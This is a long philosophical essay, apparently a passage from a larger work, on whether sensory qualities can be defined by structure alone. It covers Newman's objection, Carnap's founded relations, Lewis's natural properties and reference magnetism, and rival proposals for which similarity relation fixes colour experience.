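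The remedy is not enough for Carnap, because his description has to fit exactly one relation. Every relation has a converse, as "later than" is the converse of "earlier than", and if people can experience one they can presumably experience the other. A chain of three experiences is still a chain when read backwards, so two of the six lists are founded and the description fits both. Carnap can avoid this if the pattern of real experience is irregular enough to differ from its converse. But foundedness only narrows the candidates, and something else has to ensure that exactly one remains.

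A founded relation can also yield the wrong qualities. In one of Goodman's examples, a person has an experience of something white, round and hard, another of something black, square and hard, and a third of something white, square and soft. Any two of these experiences are alike in one respect, so all three can end up in one quality class, although there is no quality that all three share. Goodman also considered two shades of blue that always occur side by side. The same experiences contain both, so Carnap's method treats the two shades as a single quality.

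In *Policing the Aufbau* (1969), Lewis replied that Carnap was looking for serviceable replacements for our ordinary concepts, which need to work only in actual circumstances and may occasionally go wrong. This is a good defence of Carnap, but it does not help someone who says that a quality is nothing more than its position. If the method gives the same position to two shades that always occur together, he has to say that they are one shade and cannot treat the result as a tolerable error.

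### Lewis's natural properties

Lewis said that Goodman had persuaded him early in his career that all properties are equal. He gave up this view in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), where he held that some properties, which he called natural, make the things that have them objectively alike and give them their causal powers. Other properties, which he called gruesome after Goodman's "grue", can group together things that have nothing to do with one another. Naturalness comes in degrees, and some properties are perfectly natural. The same is true of relations.

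Goodman denied that there is any such distinction. In his view, we can compare a description only with other descriptions, not with the structure of the world, so calling a kind "natural" can only mean that it is habitual or traditional, or at most that it suits some new purpose. Lewis replied by appealing to common sense. He was more certain that sharing greenness is a real similarity and sharing grueness is not than of any premise in Goodman's arguments. This seems fair for green and grue, since hardly anyone hesitates over that case. The appeal gives less support to claims about relations between a bat's auditory states, because we have no common-sense view about which of those are real similarities.

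MacBride argues that Lewis saw himself as continuing Carnap's work here. In a 1991 speech, Lewis counted "the metaphysician Carnap" among his philosophical ancestors, although Carnap is famous for rejecting metaphysics. A letter from the following year helps explain why. Lewis's former student Philip Bricker had suggested that naturalness is part of logic, and Lewis advised him to cite the last paragraph of section 154 of the *Aufbau*, where Carnap makes the same suggestion about foundedness. MacBride adds that *Policing the Aufbau* already relied on a distinction between genuine and spurious similarity.

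The letter shows that Lewis saw the resemblance, but not that he got the idea of naturalness from Carnap. The two notions also differ in a way that matters for sensory qualities. Carnap's founded relations can be experienced, while Lewis's natural relations are natural whether or not anyone could notice them. For example, a natural relation among the states of a woman's visual cortex might be something only a physiologist could discover.

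Lewis also used naturalness to explain reference, in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984). Hilary Putnam had argued that an ideal scientific theory cannot be false. As long as the world contains enough things, we can assign referents to the theory's words in a way that makes it true, and Putnam thought that nothing about our use of the words excludes this assignment. The argument resembles Newman's. Lewis agreed that it refutes the view that our words refer to whatever would make our total theory true. He concluded that reference also depends on naturalness. Among the interpretations that fit our use of a word, the more natural ones are more eligible. Philosophers now call this thesis reference magnetism.

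Putnam had foreseen such replies. He said that adding "our words refer to natural properties" to our theory is just adding more theory, and that we can reinterpret the word "natural" along with the rest. Lewis answered that the right interpretation has to conform to the constraint itself, whether or not anyone has stated it, rather than make a sentence stating it true.

Scholars dispute how far Lewis held reference magnetism as a theory of words. Wolfgang Schwarz denies that he did, and Brian Weatherson accepts many of Schwarz's criticisms but finds some truth in the usual reading. On MacBride's reading, naturalness matters mainly in Lewis's account of thought. Lewis imagined a man who, for no special reason, expects unexamined emeralds to be grue. We could always explain someone's behaviour by attributing to him this belief and a matching desire for grue things, instead of the ordinary belief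 and desire about green. We don't, because treating a person as rational partly means preferring to attribute reasonable beliefs and desires to him, and Lewis held that these concern fairly natural properties. Language then expresses thoughts that already have natural contents.

Both readings have much the same consequences for the word "similar". Either the word itself tends to refer to a natural relation, or the beliefs we express with it tend to be about one. In both cases the constraint applies to the person who attributes the qualities. It helps settle what a scientist means when she says that two of a pigeon's states are similar, and it does not require the pigeon to have any thoughts about similarity.

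### In the sentence or in the theory of reference

Carnap and Lewis therefore put the restriction in different places, as Chalmers, in *From the Aufbau to the Canberra Plan*, points out. Carnap writes it into the sentence. Applied to four sensory states, his version is

(A) There is a natural relation that arranges these states in a ring.

Lewis leaves it out of the sentence and puts it in the theory of what makes words refer. His version is

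(B) Similarity arranges these states in a ring,

where "similarity" refers to the relation that best combines two virtues, fitting what we say about similarity and being natural.

The two sentences have different contents. Someone who thinks there are no natural relations must reject (A), and someone who lacks the concept cannot understand it. (B) does not mention naturalness, and people could use it for centuries without ever hearing of the idea. (B) also concerns one particular relation, whereas (A) is true if any natural relation arranges the states in a ring. If "similarity" refers to one natural relation and a different one arranges the states in a ring, (A) is true and (B) is false.

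Lewis's version works only if the word "similarity" stays in the sentence. A variable doesn't refer to anything in particular, so a theory of reference has no effect on it. If we replace "similarity" with a variable that ranges over all relations, the sentence is trivial again, however natural the referents of our other words are. A structuralist who wants a Ramsey sentence therefore has to restrict the variable, which leads back to (A).

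If any relation counts, we can know a priori from Newman's proof that some relation arranges the four states in a ring. If the relation must be natural, the proof fails, because the relation it constructs is a list of pairs that may not be natural. We then have to examine the states to find out whether (A) is true.

It is harder to say whether we can know (B) a priori. Suppose someone introduces "similarity" as a name for whatever relation arranges the states in a ring. Some relation always fits this description perfectly. If fit counted for more than naturalness, the word would refer to that relation, however unnatural, and (B) could not be false. Naturalness makes a difference only if the word can refer to a natural relation that fits imperfectly rather than an unnatural one that fits perfectly. Lewis needs this to be possible, because he wants to allow that even an ideal theory could be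 false. But he doesn't say how to weigh fit against naturalness, so in hard cases it remains unclear what the word refers to.

Chalmers poses a dilemma about whether the appeal to naturalness changes what we can know a priori. If it doesn't, we can still infer the ring from the number of states, and Newman's objection stands. If it does, understanding the sentence involves some grasp of naturalness, and Lewis has relied tacitly on the primitive concept that Carnap used openly. A defender of Lewis could reply that the speaker can't know a priori whether (B) is true because facts about the world, which she need not know, fix what "similarity" refers to. That seems right about a word already in use. But to say what would make (B) false, we have to compare natural relations with gruesome ones, so anyone who relies on (B) to answer Newman needs the concept of naturalness, even if the ordinary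 speaker does not.

Whichever place we choose, the word "natural" must keep its meaning. If we also replaced N in (A) with a variable, the sentence would require only that some relation that forms a ring have some property. We could satisfy it by drawing up a list that forms a ring and letting the variable stand for the property of being that list.

Dorr and Hawthorne suggest that the debate about naturalness should concentrate on something like the Ramsey sentence of Lewis's theory. They collect Lewis's claims about how naturalness relates to other things, such as the claim that everything about a world depends on its perfectly natural properties, and ask how many of these claims a single ranking of properties can satisfy. This is a fair test of the theory because the other terms keep their meaning. They also warn against circular reductions. If we explain "natural" partly by similarity,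 we can't then explain similarity by "natural". A structuralist about qualities is especially likely to argue in this circle, because the first role Lewis gives natural properties is to make things alike. To avoid it, the structuralist has to explain naturalness by something other than similarity, such as causal powers or laws.

### Four coins on a table

The four coins from the pocket illustrate the effect of the restriction. Suppose that touching is a natural relation and that the other relations we might define on the coins are not. If we lay the coins on a table in a row, in the order penny, nickel, dime, quarter, each coin touches the next, but the quarter does not touch the penny, as it would have to in a ring. The row therefore matches the ring of hues on only five of the six pairs. If we push the coins into a square, so that each touches two others and the coins at opposite corners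 do not touch, all six pairs match.

The claim that a natural relation arranges the coins in a ring is therefore false of the row and true of the square. Both contain the same coins, so counting them cannot show whether the claim is true. The row also illustrates Lewis's balance of fit and naturalness. A bare list of pairs fits the ring perfectly, while touching, which is more natural, fits all but one pair. If "similarity" nevertheless refers to touching, the claim that similarity forms a ring is false of the row, as it should be.

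Whether the square of coins has the structure of the hues depends on which relations we count as natural. Each hue is at distance 1 from its neighbours and 2 from its opposite, and the square matches this if we measure distance by counting steps between touching coins. But straight-line distance has at least as good a claim to be natural, and by that measure the square doesn't match. If the coins are the same size and neighbouring centres are 1 apart, the centres at opposite corners are about 1.41 apart, not 2. No other arrangement of the coins gives the right straight-line distances either. If the red and green coins are 2 apart, a coin at distance 1 from both must lie exactly midway between them, and the yellow and blue coins cannot both be there.

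If we count too many relations as natural, the definition becomes trivial again. In order of weight, the coins are the dime, the penny, the nickel and the quarter. We can define two coins as related if they are adjacent in this order or are the lightest and the heaviest. This relation forms a ring, wherever the coins lie on the table. We defined it in a few words from weight, which seems as natural as any property of a coin. To exclude it, a defender of the restriction has to say that a relation can be less natural than the one we used to define it.

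The coins in the square pass the test even with a sensible choice of relation, yet they have no colour sensations. A richer structure would not change this. Someone could hang several hundred grey beads on wires so that the distances between the beads match the similarities between several hundred colours, as nearly as three dimensions allow. Distance is a natural relation if anything is, but the beads would have no colour sensations either. The restriction removes the triviality that Newman found, but it does not give a sufficient condition for having qualities.

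A structuralist could accept that the beads have the qualities, though few would want to. He could instead say that only sensory states count, but then he must explain what makes a state sensory. It is more promising to add a requirement of naturalness to the theory of the four cards, which already requires the cards to cause the states. The similarity between those states could then no longer be an arbitrary list of pairs.

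This combination is still too weak. Suppose the four cards produce activity in four small patches of a woman's cortex, and the patches happen to lie in a square. The relation of touching then arranges the four states in a ring. She also chooses the cards that the theory predicts, but her reason is unrelated to where the patches are, and she would choose the same cards if the patches lay in a row. The relation is natural and has the right structure, and the states have the right causes, but the relation plays no part in how the colours look to her. Requiring a natural relation therefore excludes gerrymandered relations but not irrelevant ones. To exclude irrelevant relations, the definition needs something like Shoemaker's condition that the relation itself tends to produce beliefs about likeness.

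The definition still needs naturalness if it includes Shoemaker's causal condition. That condition already contains the restriction to natural relations if only fairly natural relations can have effects, as Lewis's link between naturalness and causal powers suggests. But if gruesome relations can also figure in laws, the restriction has to be stated separately.

### Is naturalness a structural notion?

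A critic can grant all this and object that the structuralist has changed his view, since he set out to explain qualities by structure alone and now relies on a distinction between relations that have the same structure. Psillos pressed a general version of this charge against structuralism in the philosophy of science. In *Carnap's Philosophical Neutrality Between Realism and Instrumentalism*, Friedman (2012) reports Psillos's conclusion that we must add some non-structural information, for instance about which relations are natural, to escape Newman's objection. In *The Structure, the Whole Structure and Nothing but the Structure?*, Psillos (2004) argues that we need a substantive assumption of this kind before we can even speak of "the structure" of something. The coins support his argument, because they form three different rings in extension and so have no single structure until we say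 which relation we mean.

Carnap tried to meet the charge by counting foundedness as a concept of logic, on the grounds that it is general. Concepts such as "electron" or "sensation" belong to a particular domain of objects, but one can ask whether relations in any domain are founded. MacBride explains that "founded" applies to relations, not things, and in this respect resembles the universal quantifier, which logicians can also treat as a predicate of predicates.

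Friedman objected in 1987 that an experienceable relation must be one we can point to, and that Carnap's project was to free science from pointing. MacBride replies that Carnap only wanted statements that people with different experiences can share. A relation is founded if someone can experience what its pairs have in common, and this can be true of relations in anybody's experience. Thomas Uebel objected that foundedness is less general than the concepts of logic, because there could be domains without any founded relations. MacBride concedes this but argues that, on Carnap's view, people could share no substantial knowledge of such a domain, so foundedness applies wherever shared knowledge is possible. Gottlob Frege had similarly counted number as a logical concept because it applies to everything thinkable.

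This makes Carnap's suggestion intelligible, but generality is a weak test of whether a notion is logical. Bueno and Meier (2019), in *Structuralism, Empiricism, and Newman's Objection*, note that the concept of an object is just as general and arguably isn't logical. They add that a logical notion would hold universally and so could not rule anything out. This second argument is inadequate as stated, because "there are exactly four things" uses only logical vocabulary and rules out a great deal.

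A better argument for their conclusion uses Alfred Tarski's account of logic, on which a notion is logical only if rearranging the objects makes no difference to it. In the example of the coins in the square, touching forms the ring penny, nickel, dime, quarter. If we exchange the dime and the quarter in every pair on the list, we get the ring penny, nickel, quarter, dime. A notion that is logical in Tarski's sense applies to both rings or to neither. Carnap introduced foundedness to accept one of these rings and reject the other, so foundedness can't do that and also be logical in Tarski's sense.

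Foundedness also conflicts with Carnap's own rejection of metaphysics. He wrote earlier in the *Aufbau* that science is concerned only with which objects a relation connects, and that what the relation is in itself is a question for metaphysics. Founded and arbitrary relations differ in what connects their members, so the distinction between them is metaphysical by this standard. MacBride concludes that Carnap violated his own division between science and metaphysics.

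In the 1950s, as Friedman describes, Carnap let the variables of the Ramsey sentence range over mathematical objects such as numbers and classes, and no longer required the relations among them to be founded. The Ramsey sentence then means that the observable events fit into some abstract model. Friedman thinks this may have given Carnap the neutrality he wanted between people who believe in unobservable things and people who treat theories as tools for prediction. This approach would not satisfy a structuralist about qualities, who wants to say something about a woman's sensory states and not only about her choices among the cards.

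Chalmers accepts that naturalness is not a logical notion but doubts that this matters much. He argues that everyone needs some non-logical notion to avoid Newman's objection, and that naturalness may still count as structural in a broad sense. Structure attracted Carnap because it promised objectivity, and "there are natural properties arranged in this way" is a more objective starting point than a description that takes mass and charge for granted. The choice of which notion to leave unexplained is partly open, and Chalmers lists concepts of space and time, of laws and of experience as alternatives. A philosopher might define experiences by their causes and effects, causation by laws, and laws by regularities in space and time. But if space and time are then defined by our experience of them, the definitions become circular, no term has a fixed meaning, and Newman's objection returns.

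The important question about qualities is which concepts the structuralist has to leave unexplained. If he took "reddish" as basic, he would have given up on explaining qualities. "Natural", "law" and "cause" are different, because someone can understand them without ever having seen a colour. So he can add naturalness, and the resulting view still explains qualities by relations among them, though not by structure alone.

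Restricting the definition to natural relations leaves one gap that Lewis could accept in physics. A sentence stating that some natural properties are arranged in a certain way does not identify those properties. Lewis held that other natural properties could have taken the places of mass and charge, and that we could never express or grasp the difference. Chalmers denies that we can treat colour sensations in the same way, since we plausibly know what phenomenal redness is like and have a concept of it. The restriction neither supports nor undermines the structuralist's reply that the sentence leaves nothing out.

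Bueno and Meier openly give up pure structuralism. They keep Carnap's founded relations but treat them as empirical, requiring that we can experience them directly or through instruments. They also hold that relations are more than their extensions, so they count "is taller than" and "is neither shorter than nor the same height as" as different relations even though both connect the same pairs. Their proposal is meant to suit several philosophies of science. A strict empiricist can restrict it to relations that we observe with the naked eye, a more liberal one can add those that instruments reveal in much the way eyes do, and a realist can include anything that instruments detect. In each case, we have to investigate to find out whether a relation of the permitted kind has the structure in question.

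Requiring that relations be detectable answers Newman's objection, and researchers know how to apply this requirement. They can record from a monkey's visual cortex and measure relations among its states without first settling what makes a relation natural. But detectability is a weaker requirement than naturalness. With a kitchen scale, anyone can establish that two coins are either next to each other in weight or the lightest and heaviest of the set, so the ring we contrived from weight is detectable. Instruments will likewise detect many relations among brain states, including some that nobody would call similarity.

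## Degrees of naturalness and the distance from physics to sensation

Lewis thought that all perfectly natural properties belong to fundamental physics. His examples are mass, charge, and the flavour and colour of quarks ("colour" here is a kind of charge, unrelated to vision), and they include no similarity between sensations. If only perfectly natural relations could fix sensory qualities, no creature would have sensory qualities, so a structuralist needs relations that are natural enough without being perfectly natural.

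Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, explains how some properties can be less natural than others. We can define other properties from the perfectly natural ones, and the longer the chain of definitions has to be, the less natural the property is. He ranks silver things as a more natural class than metal things, followed by green things and then grue things. Cats and puddles need long chains, but a thoroughly miscellaneous class would need a far longer one.

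Drobňák (2021), in *Lewisian Naturalness and a new Sceptical Challenge*, uses a simplified example from the philosopher Theodore Sider. A hydrogen atom exists when there is an electron and a proton and the electron orbits the proton. This definition uses "and" twice. Defining water takes the definition of hydrogen twice, a definition of oxygen and a description of the chemical bonds. Defining wood would require describing every kind of molecule in it. Water has a shorter definition than wood, so being water is more natural than being wooden.

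### A similarity between brain states

Suppose the four cards affect two nerve cells, J and K, in the woman's visual cortex. The red card makes both cells fire, the yellow card only J, the green card neither, and the blue card only K. A neuroscientist might measure how different two states are by counting the cells that behave differently in them. The count is 1 for neighbouring hues and 2 for opposite ones, the same as their distances in the ring of hues.

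Let J(x) mean that cell J fires in state x, and K(x) that cell K does. Two states are close when

(J(x) ↔ J(y)) ↔ ¬(K(x) ↔ K(y)),

where ↔ means "if and only if" and ¬ means "not". In words, the states agree about one cell and differ about the other. The definition has four connectives.

A bare list of pairs has to describe both states in every entry. The red state, J(x) & K(x), needs one connective, yellow and blue need two each, and green needs three. A ring of four has eight entries, because closeness holds in both directions, and each state occurs in four of them. The descriptions therefore use 4 × (1 + 2 + 2 + 3) = 32 connectives. Joining the two descriptions within each entry takes another 8, and joining the entries with "or" takes 7, for a total of 47.

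To restate these in terms of physics, we have to replace each mention of a firing cell with a description of particles. If each replacement adds a thousand connectives, the neuroscientist's definition, which mentions a cell four times, grows to 4,004 connectives. The list, which mentions a cell 32 times, grows to 32,047.

The measure works even better against lists when there are more states. There are 100! (about 2⁵²⁵) ways to copy a target structure without symmetries onto a hundred states. But a language with 20 symbols has fewer than 2⁴³³ expressions of at most 100 symbols, so fewer than one copy in a billion billion billion has a definition that short. If a scientist finds the target structure in a relation she can define this briefly, she has learned something about the states that Newman's theorem did not guarantee.

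### Problems with counting symbols

A few deviant relations have short definitions, some of them shorter than the definition of the relation we want. As Dorr and Hawthorne explain, a definition in this sense only has to give necessary and sufficient conditions. A relation that we first wrote as a list with 47 connectives may therefore have a much shorter definition, and with four states all three possible rings do. The table counts the connectives in each definition in two vocabularies, one with J and K and the other with J and M, where M(x) means that in state x both cells fire or neither does.

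| Two states are close when | Resulting ring | Length with J and K | Length with J and M |
|---|---|---|---|
| exactly one cell differs between them | red, yellow, green, blue | 4 | 2 |
| cell K differs between them | red, yellow, blue, green | 2 | 4 |
| cell J differs between them | red, green, yellow, blue | 2 | 2 |

If J and K are the basic vocabulary, a difference in K has a shorter definition than the neuroscientist's relation. But a difference in K is an absurd account of similarity. It makes two states close when K fires in one and not in the other, which puts red close to green and opposite to blue. If J and M are the basic vocabulary, the neuroscientist's relation has the shorter definition, ¬(M(x) ↔ M(y)), and K is the complex notion, since it fires exactly when J(x) ↔ M(x). Both vocabularies can describe the same things.

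Lewis would say that definitions must use the vocabulary of the perfectly natural properties, so we need a way to tell which properties those are. He wanted them to be independent of one another and everything else to depend on them, but Dorr and Hawthorne point out that if one set of properties meets these conditions, so do others, such as the set of their negations. Likewise, J and M are as independent of each other as J and K are, and they determine just as much about the states. It is also not obvious how to measure a definition's complexity. Dorr and Hawthorne think it would be in the spirit of Lewis's proposal to count "or" as more complex than "and", or to use the size of the smallest Turing machine that prints the definition.

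A further problem is that many sensory relations may be definable only by a very long list of alternatives. If a bee's colour states resemble one another in the same way as a woman's, the definition has to list one arrangement of particles for human nerve tissue, another for a bee's, and so on for every kind of creature that shares the relation. Each added alternative makes the relation less natural. By this measure, a relation confined to the woman's cortex would be more natural than the one she shares with the bee, although only the shared relation would let us compare their qualities.

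### Williams's arithmetical interpretation

The measure also has trouble with deviant candidates that do not depend on the ordinary ones. Williams (2007), in *Eligibility and Inscrutability*, raises this problem for Lewis's theory of reference. He starts from a simple version of the theory, in which we collect all the platitudes that people take to be too obvious to question and call them the total theory. Of the interpretations of the language that make the total theory true, the correct one is the one that gives the words the most natural referents.

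Putnam's deviant interpretations shuffle the referents of the ordinary one. For instance, "Billy" refers to the Taj Mahal and "the Taj Mahal" to Billy, and we adjust every predicate to make up for the swap. If the ordinary definition of a predicate takes n symbols, the only definition we can give of the shuffled one takes at least n + 1. Williams accepts this as a good reply to Putnam, but notes that the shuffled predicate might have a shorter definition that we have missed.

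He then builds an interpretation from scratch, using a method that the logician Leon Henkin introduced in 1949 to show that every consistent theory has a model. Suppose a theory contains just two sentences, "Something is a dog" and "Something is not a dog". The construction has four steps:

1. Add a name for an example of each claim, so that the theory now also contains "Fido is a dog" and "Betsy is not a dog".
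2. Extend the theory consistently until, for every sentence of the language, it contains either the sentence or its negation.
3. Use the names themselves as the objects, treating two names as one object if the theory contains the statement that they are identical. Let "dog" apply to a name exactly when the theory contains the sentence that calls its bearer a dog.
4. Replace the names with numbers, here 0 for "Fido" and 1 for "Betsy".

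In the resulting model, "dog" applies to 0 and not to 1, and both original sentences are true. Williams applies the method to the total theory, assuming it is consistent with there being only finitely many things. If n things are enough, the numbers below n can serve as the objects, and we can specify each predicate by listing the numbers it applies to. The whole arithmetical interpretation then has some finite length, say m connectives.

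We can imagine a world just like ours from the quarks up, except that its quarks consist of smaller particles. People there accept the same platitudes, so the arithmetical interpretation still makes their total theory true and still has length m. But only the properties of the smaller particles are perfectly natural there, so the definitions of "human" and "table" are longer. With enough further layers below these, the ordinary interpretation takes more than m connectives. In such a world, which Williams calls Pythagorean, people's words refer to numbers, although the people behave exactly as we do.

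Williams finds this incredible, because a difference below the level of quarks should not turn talk about dogs into talk about numbers. Our own world might also be Pythagorean. Both m and the length of a definition of "human" in terms of quarks are enormous, and nobody knows which is greater. Even if our world is not Pythagorean, we have no grounds for believing that it isn't, so we would not know what our own words refer to.

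### Drobňák's reply and a sensory version

Drobňák replies that Williams has shown only that the truth of the total theory on the arithmetical interpretation does not depend on microphysics. The naturalness of the interpretation may still depend on it. An interpretation has a degree of naturalness only if we can define it in fundamental terms. If one interpretation is defined in mathematical terms and another in microphysical terms, we cannot compare the lengths of their definitions, because nobody has a rule for converting one kind of connective into the other. Drobňák therefore requires that all candidates have definitions in the same fundamental terms.

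For numbers, this means defining them in terms of microphysics. Drobňák suggests using Ramsey's method to define each number by its role in a theory that also contains words for physical things. Such a definition includes the definitions of all those other words. Every referent in the arithmetical interpretation would need a definition of this kind, while some referents in the ordinary interpretation can be defined directly. He concludes that the arithmetical interpretation probably has the longer definition.

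Drobňák is right that the lengths of the definitions must be comparable, but his estimate is less secure. He doesn't work out the length of any definition, and some philosophers have defined numbers using only logic and classes. If classes are among the fundamental notions, discovering that quarks have parts wouldn't make those definitions longer.

His requirement also allows a similar problem for sensory states. Suppose the woman sees each card once, in the order red, yellow, blue, green. Two of her four states count as close if no other comes between them in time, or if one is the earliest and the other the latest. This gives the ring red, yellow, blue, green, in which red is close to green. The definition uses only "earlier than" and logic. Lewis counted relations in space and time as fundamental, along with the properties of particles, so this definition and the neuroscientist's use the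 same vocabulary. New layers below the quarks lengthen the description of a firing cell but don't change "earlier than". With enough layers, the ring in time becomes more natural than the similarity between the brain states.

This also works for arbitrary lists. We can identify each of a hundred states by how many of the others came before it, and then about two million connectives are enough to list any pairs. Nobody knows whether a definition of the woman's neural similarity in terms of quarks would be shorter than that.

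A defender of natural relations can object that the order of the cards has no effect on what she points to, and that the ring would change if she saw the cards again in a different order. These are good objections, but they are about causes and laws, not the length of a definition.

### Natural relations above physics

The argument for Pythagorean worlds assumes that perfectly natural properties exist only at the lowest level. Without this assumption, adding layers below the quarks need not make anything higher up less natural. Jonathan Schaffer argued in 2004 that sciences other than physics also discover natural properties, because we need such properties to explain similarity, causation and laws at higher levels. On this view, a relation between patterns of firing cells could be perfectly natural no matter how long its definition in terms of quarks.

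Williams acknowledges that this would block his argument, but he finds it embarrassing that a problem about meaning should require so much metaphysics. It is less embarrassing for a structuralist about qualities, who was already looking for genuine similarities between sensory states. However, Schaffer's view conflicts with Lewis's requirement that the perfectly natural properties be a minimal basis for everything else. If physics already settles the facts of neuroscience, natural properties of nerve cells are superfluous in such a basis. Dorr and Hawthorne note this conflict, but add that Schaffer's view fits Lewis's claim that we discover natural properties empirically.

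As the table shows, if the firing of J and the firing of K are perfectly natural, we can ignore the thousand connectives needed to reach physics. But a difference in K still has a shorter definition than the neuroscientist's relation. So a structuralist who follows Schaffer should stop counting symbols within levels as well as between them, and ask which relations appear in the laws of the relevant science.

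Scientists have not agreed on such laws for sensation. Just noticeable differences, judgments of similarity and conditioned responses may order the same colours differently, and neuroscientists can compare brain states in other ways. Appealing to the mature science of sensation does not settle which relation is natural, because the dispute is partly about what that science should measure.

The choice of relation can also be circular. If a researcher prefers one relation because it produces the familiar ring of hues, she has used the quality space to choose the relation and can't then cite it as independent evidence for that space. She would have better grounds for preferring the relation if it also predicted something else, such as which colours people confuse in memory or how quickly they find a coloured shape among others.

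### Physical necessity in place of naturalness

Melia and Saatsi, who add operators for physical necessity to the Ramsey sentence, reject the restriction to natural properties. The distance between physics and the other sciences is one reason to sympathise with them. A physiologist can be right about hormones even if no property in her theory is perfectly natural. If the variables in the theory's Ramsey sentence ranged only over perfectly natural properties, the sentence would be false and the theory would fail for a reason unrelated to hormones. Relaxing the restriction to "natural enough" would again require a measure of degrees.

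If □ stands for "it is physically necessary that" and T[X] for the theory of the cards with a variable in place of closeness, a simple version of Melia and Saatsi's alternative is

∃X □T[X].

Some relation X must now satisfy the theory in every physically possible situation. This looks much more demanding than finding a list of pairs that fits what actually happens.

Zanja Yudell argues that the operators succeed only with the restriction that Melia and Saatsi reject. In the theory of the cards, suppose the woman's choices would agree with the eight predictions in every physically possible situation. For each situation, Newman's construction then gives us a list of pairs that satisfies the theory there. Let X be the relation that holds, in any situation, between exactly the pairs on that situation's list. X satisfies the theory in every situation, so the sentence is true, although X is only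 a collection of unrelated lists. The operator adds that her choices are a matter of law, but nothing about the similarity of her states. To exclude X, we have to say that some ways of collecting lists do not amount to a genuine relation, which was the purpose of the restriction to natural relations.

Shoemaker's causal condition requires more than this operator does, and a patchwork of lists seems unlikely to produce beliefs. But a structuralist who gives this answer still distinguishes genuine relations from contrived ones, even if he avoids the word "natural".

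### Can one notion do all the work?

A structuralist who appeals to natural relations needs them to make sensory states alike, produce beliefs, figure in laws, be likely referents of the word "similar", and have definitions short enough for a ranking. Dorr and Hawthorne count eleven such roles in Lewis's writings. Without taking sides for or against naturalness, they find that the properties that fill some of these roles do not fill others.

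Properties can rank differently in naturalness depending on whether we measure it by similarity or by simplicity. Suppose a property is more natural the more alike the things that share it have to be. The most natural properties are then complete descriptions, which apply only to things that are alike in every qualitative respect. Two states that share a complete description of the woman's brain must resemble each other more than two states that share only a shade of red. But the complete description is vastly longer, so it is far less natural if we measure naturalness by the length of a property's definition.

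We could instead measure a property's naturalness by how different two things must be if one has the property and the other lacks it. Then every property is as natural as its negation, and a long string of alternatives is never less natural than its least natural member, whereas measuring by length makes the string less natural with every added alternative. Dorr and Hawthorne consider other ways to connect naturalness with similarity, including adding up the naturalness of all the properties two things share and subtracting that of the properties they don't. But any two things share uncountably many properties, and Dorr and Hawthorne do not try to work out how to calculate the sum.

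"Similar" is also vague, and its meaning changes with context. When people compare faces, for example, they ignore character. Dorr and Hawthorne doubt that the question whether Bill Clinton is more similar to Albert Einstein than to Fred Astaire has a definite meaning, even when a philosopher asks us to consider every respect at once. A structuralist can't avoid this problem for sensations by asking only about similarity in colour, because he wants to explain what makes a respect of similarity a matter of colour.

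He could reply that he doesn't need all eleven roles. He needs a distinction that excludes arbitrary lists to answer Newman, and one that concerns causes to exclude irrelevant relations. He can stop requiring short definitions, and with that give up the idea that every natural relation traces back to fundamental physics. But he would then lose Lewis's ranking, which was supposed to settle what "similarity" refers to when several relations fit our use of the word about equally well.

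### Ties between natural relations

Such cases can arise without contrived definitions. Suppose each card also shifts the timing of a regular rhythm in another part of the woman's visual cortex. Relative to red, the shift is a quarter of a cycle for yellow, half for blue and three quarters for green. The states then form the ring red, yellow, blue, green when we compare them by this timing, but the ring red, yellow, green, blue when we compare them by which of J and K fire. Suppose also that the firing cells explain which cards she matches and the rhythm explains which cards she confuses in memory. Both relations are then fairly natural and affect her behaviour, but they give her different quality spaces.

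If every relation above some threshold of naturalness counts, she has both quality spaces at once, and her red is next to green in one and opposite to green in the other. A structuralist could accept this and say that she has two families of qualities. Or he could require that only one relation pass the threshold, but then she would lose her colour qualities as soon as a physiologist discovered the rhythm. The threshold is also hard to place. With a hundred states and a language of 20 symbols, there are more expressions of 122 symbols than copies of the target structure, so beyond that length, counting expressions no longer guarantees that at least one copy fails to qualify. A limit that admits definitions of nerve cells in terms of particles would be far higher.

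A ranking selects the most natural relation, even if its definition is only one connective shorter than the next. Whether a state is next to green or opposite it could then depend on our choice of K or M to describe the cells. If we rank only the relations that form a ring, the four coins in a pocket would pass again, because they have such relations and at least one must come first. If we instead rank all the relations among the states before we look at their structure, the first may be "earlier than", which has nothing to do with colour. A ranking is therefore useful only after something else, such as a causal role, has narrowed the candidates.

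Lewis accepted some indeterminacy. He thought a term refers equally to two candidates when both fit about equally well and nothing fits better. His example is Hartry Field's discussion of "mass" in Newton's physics, which could stand for either of two quantities in relativity. On this approach, a claim about the woman's colours is definitely true if it is true on both relations. Red is then definitely close to yellow, and green to blue, but there is no fact about whether the hues in each of the other four pairs are close. If a third natural relation produced the remaining ring, each pair would be close on two of the relations and opposite on the other, so no claim that two particular hues are close would be definitely true.

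Lewis defended only moderate indeterminacy, in which the rival candidates have much in common. Dorr and Hawthorne report his later suggestion that a new term can still refer if the candidates are alike enough, but fails to refer if they are too different. Two rings that differ on four of the six pairs seem too different. We might accept that a bee therefore has no definite colour qualities. This is harder to accept for the woman, who can look at the red and green cards together and would say that she can tell whether they look alike. If she is right, something about her experience must favour one of the two relations.

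## What the privileged relation could be in conscious experience

How the hues look to the woman may favour one of her two rings over the other. Four proposals bear on what the privileged relation might be once we take experience into account. They differ in their assumptions and in how far a researcher could apply them to a creature that can't describe what it sees.

### Natural dimensions of experience

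Chalmers suggested that his coordinates may have to measure natural or fundamental aspects of experience to avoid Newman's problem. A function that measures redness in bright colours and blueness in dark ones would then presumably not count as a dimension. The privileged relations are sameness and difference along the dimensions that remain.

This restriction can settle questions that similarity leaves open. Davies (2014), in *The inscrutability of colour similarity*, explains that some hues are binary and others unique. Every orange looks reddish and yellowish, but some shades of yellow have no trace of red or green. On Chalmers's two hue axes, red is (1, 0) and yellow is (0, −1), so an orange midway between them is (½, −½). If we replace each pair of coordinates (a, b) with (a − b, a + b), this orange becomes (1, 0) and red becomes (1, 1).

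The new coordinates multiply all straight-line distances by √2, so they preserve which of two hues is more similar to a third. But they treat orange as pure and red as a mixture. If the natural dimensions run from green to red and from yellow to blue, the old coordinates are right and the new ones are wrong, though we couldn't discover this by comparing similarities. Chalmers sees it as an advantage of coordinates that they can capture the special status of the unique hues.

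The suggestion depends on which aspects of experience are natural, and no pattern of numbers determines that. One advantage over Lewis's version of naturalness is that if some aspects of experience are fundamental in their own right, we needn't trace them back to quarks through a long chain of definitions. But a structuralist who thinks that experience is wholly physical can't treat any of its aspects as fundamental in this way, and has to explain what makes an aspect of experience natural when it doesn't appear in physics.

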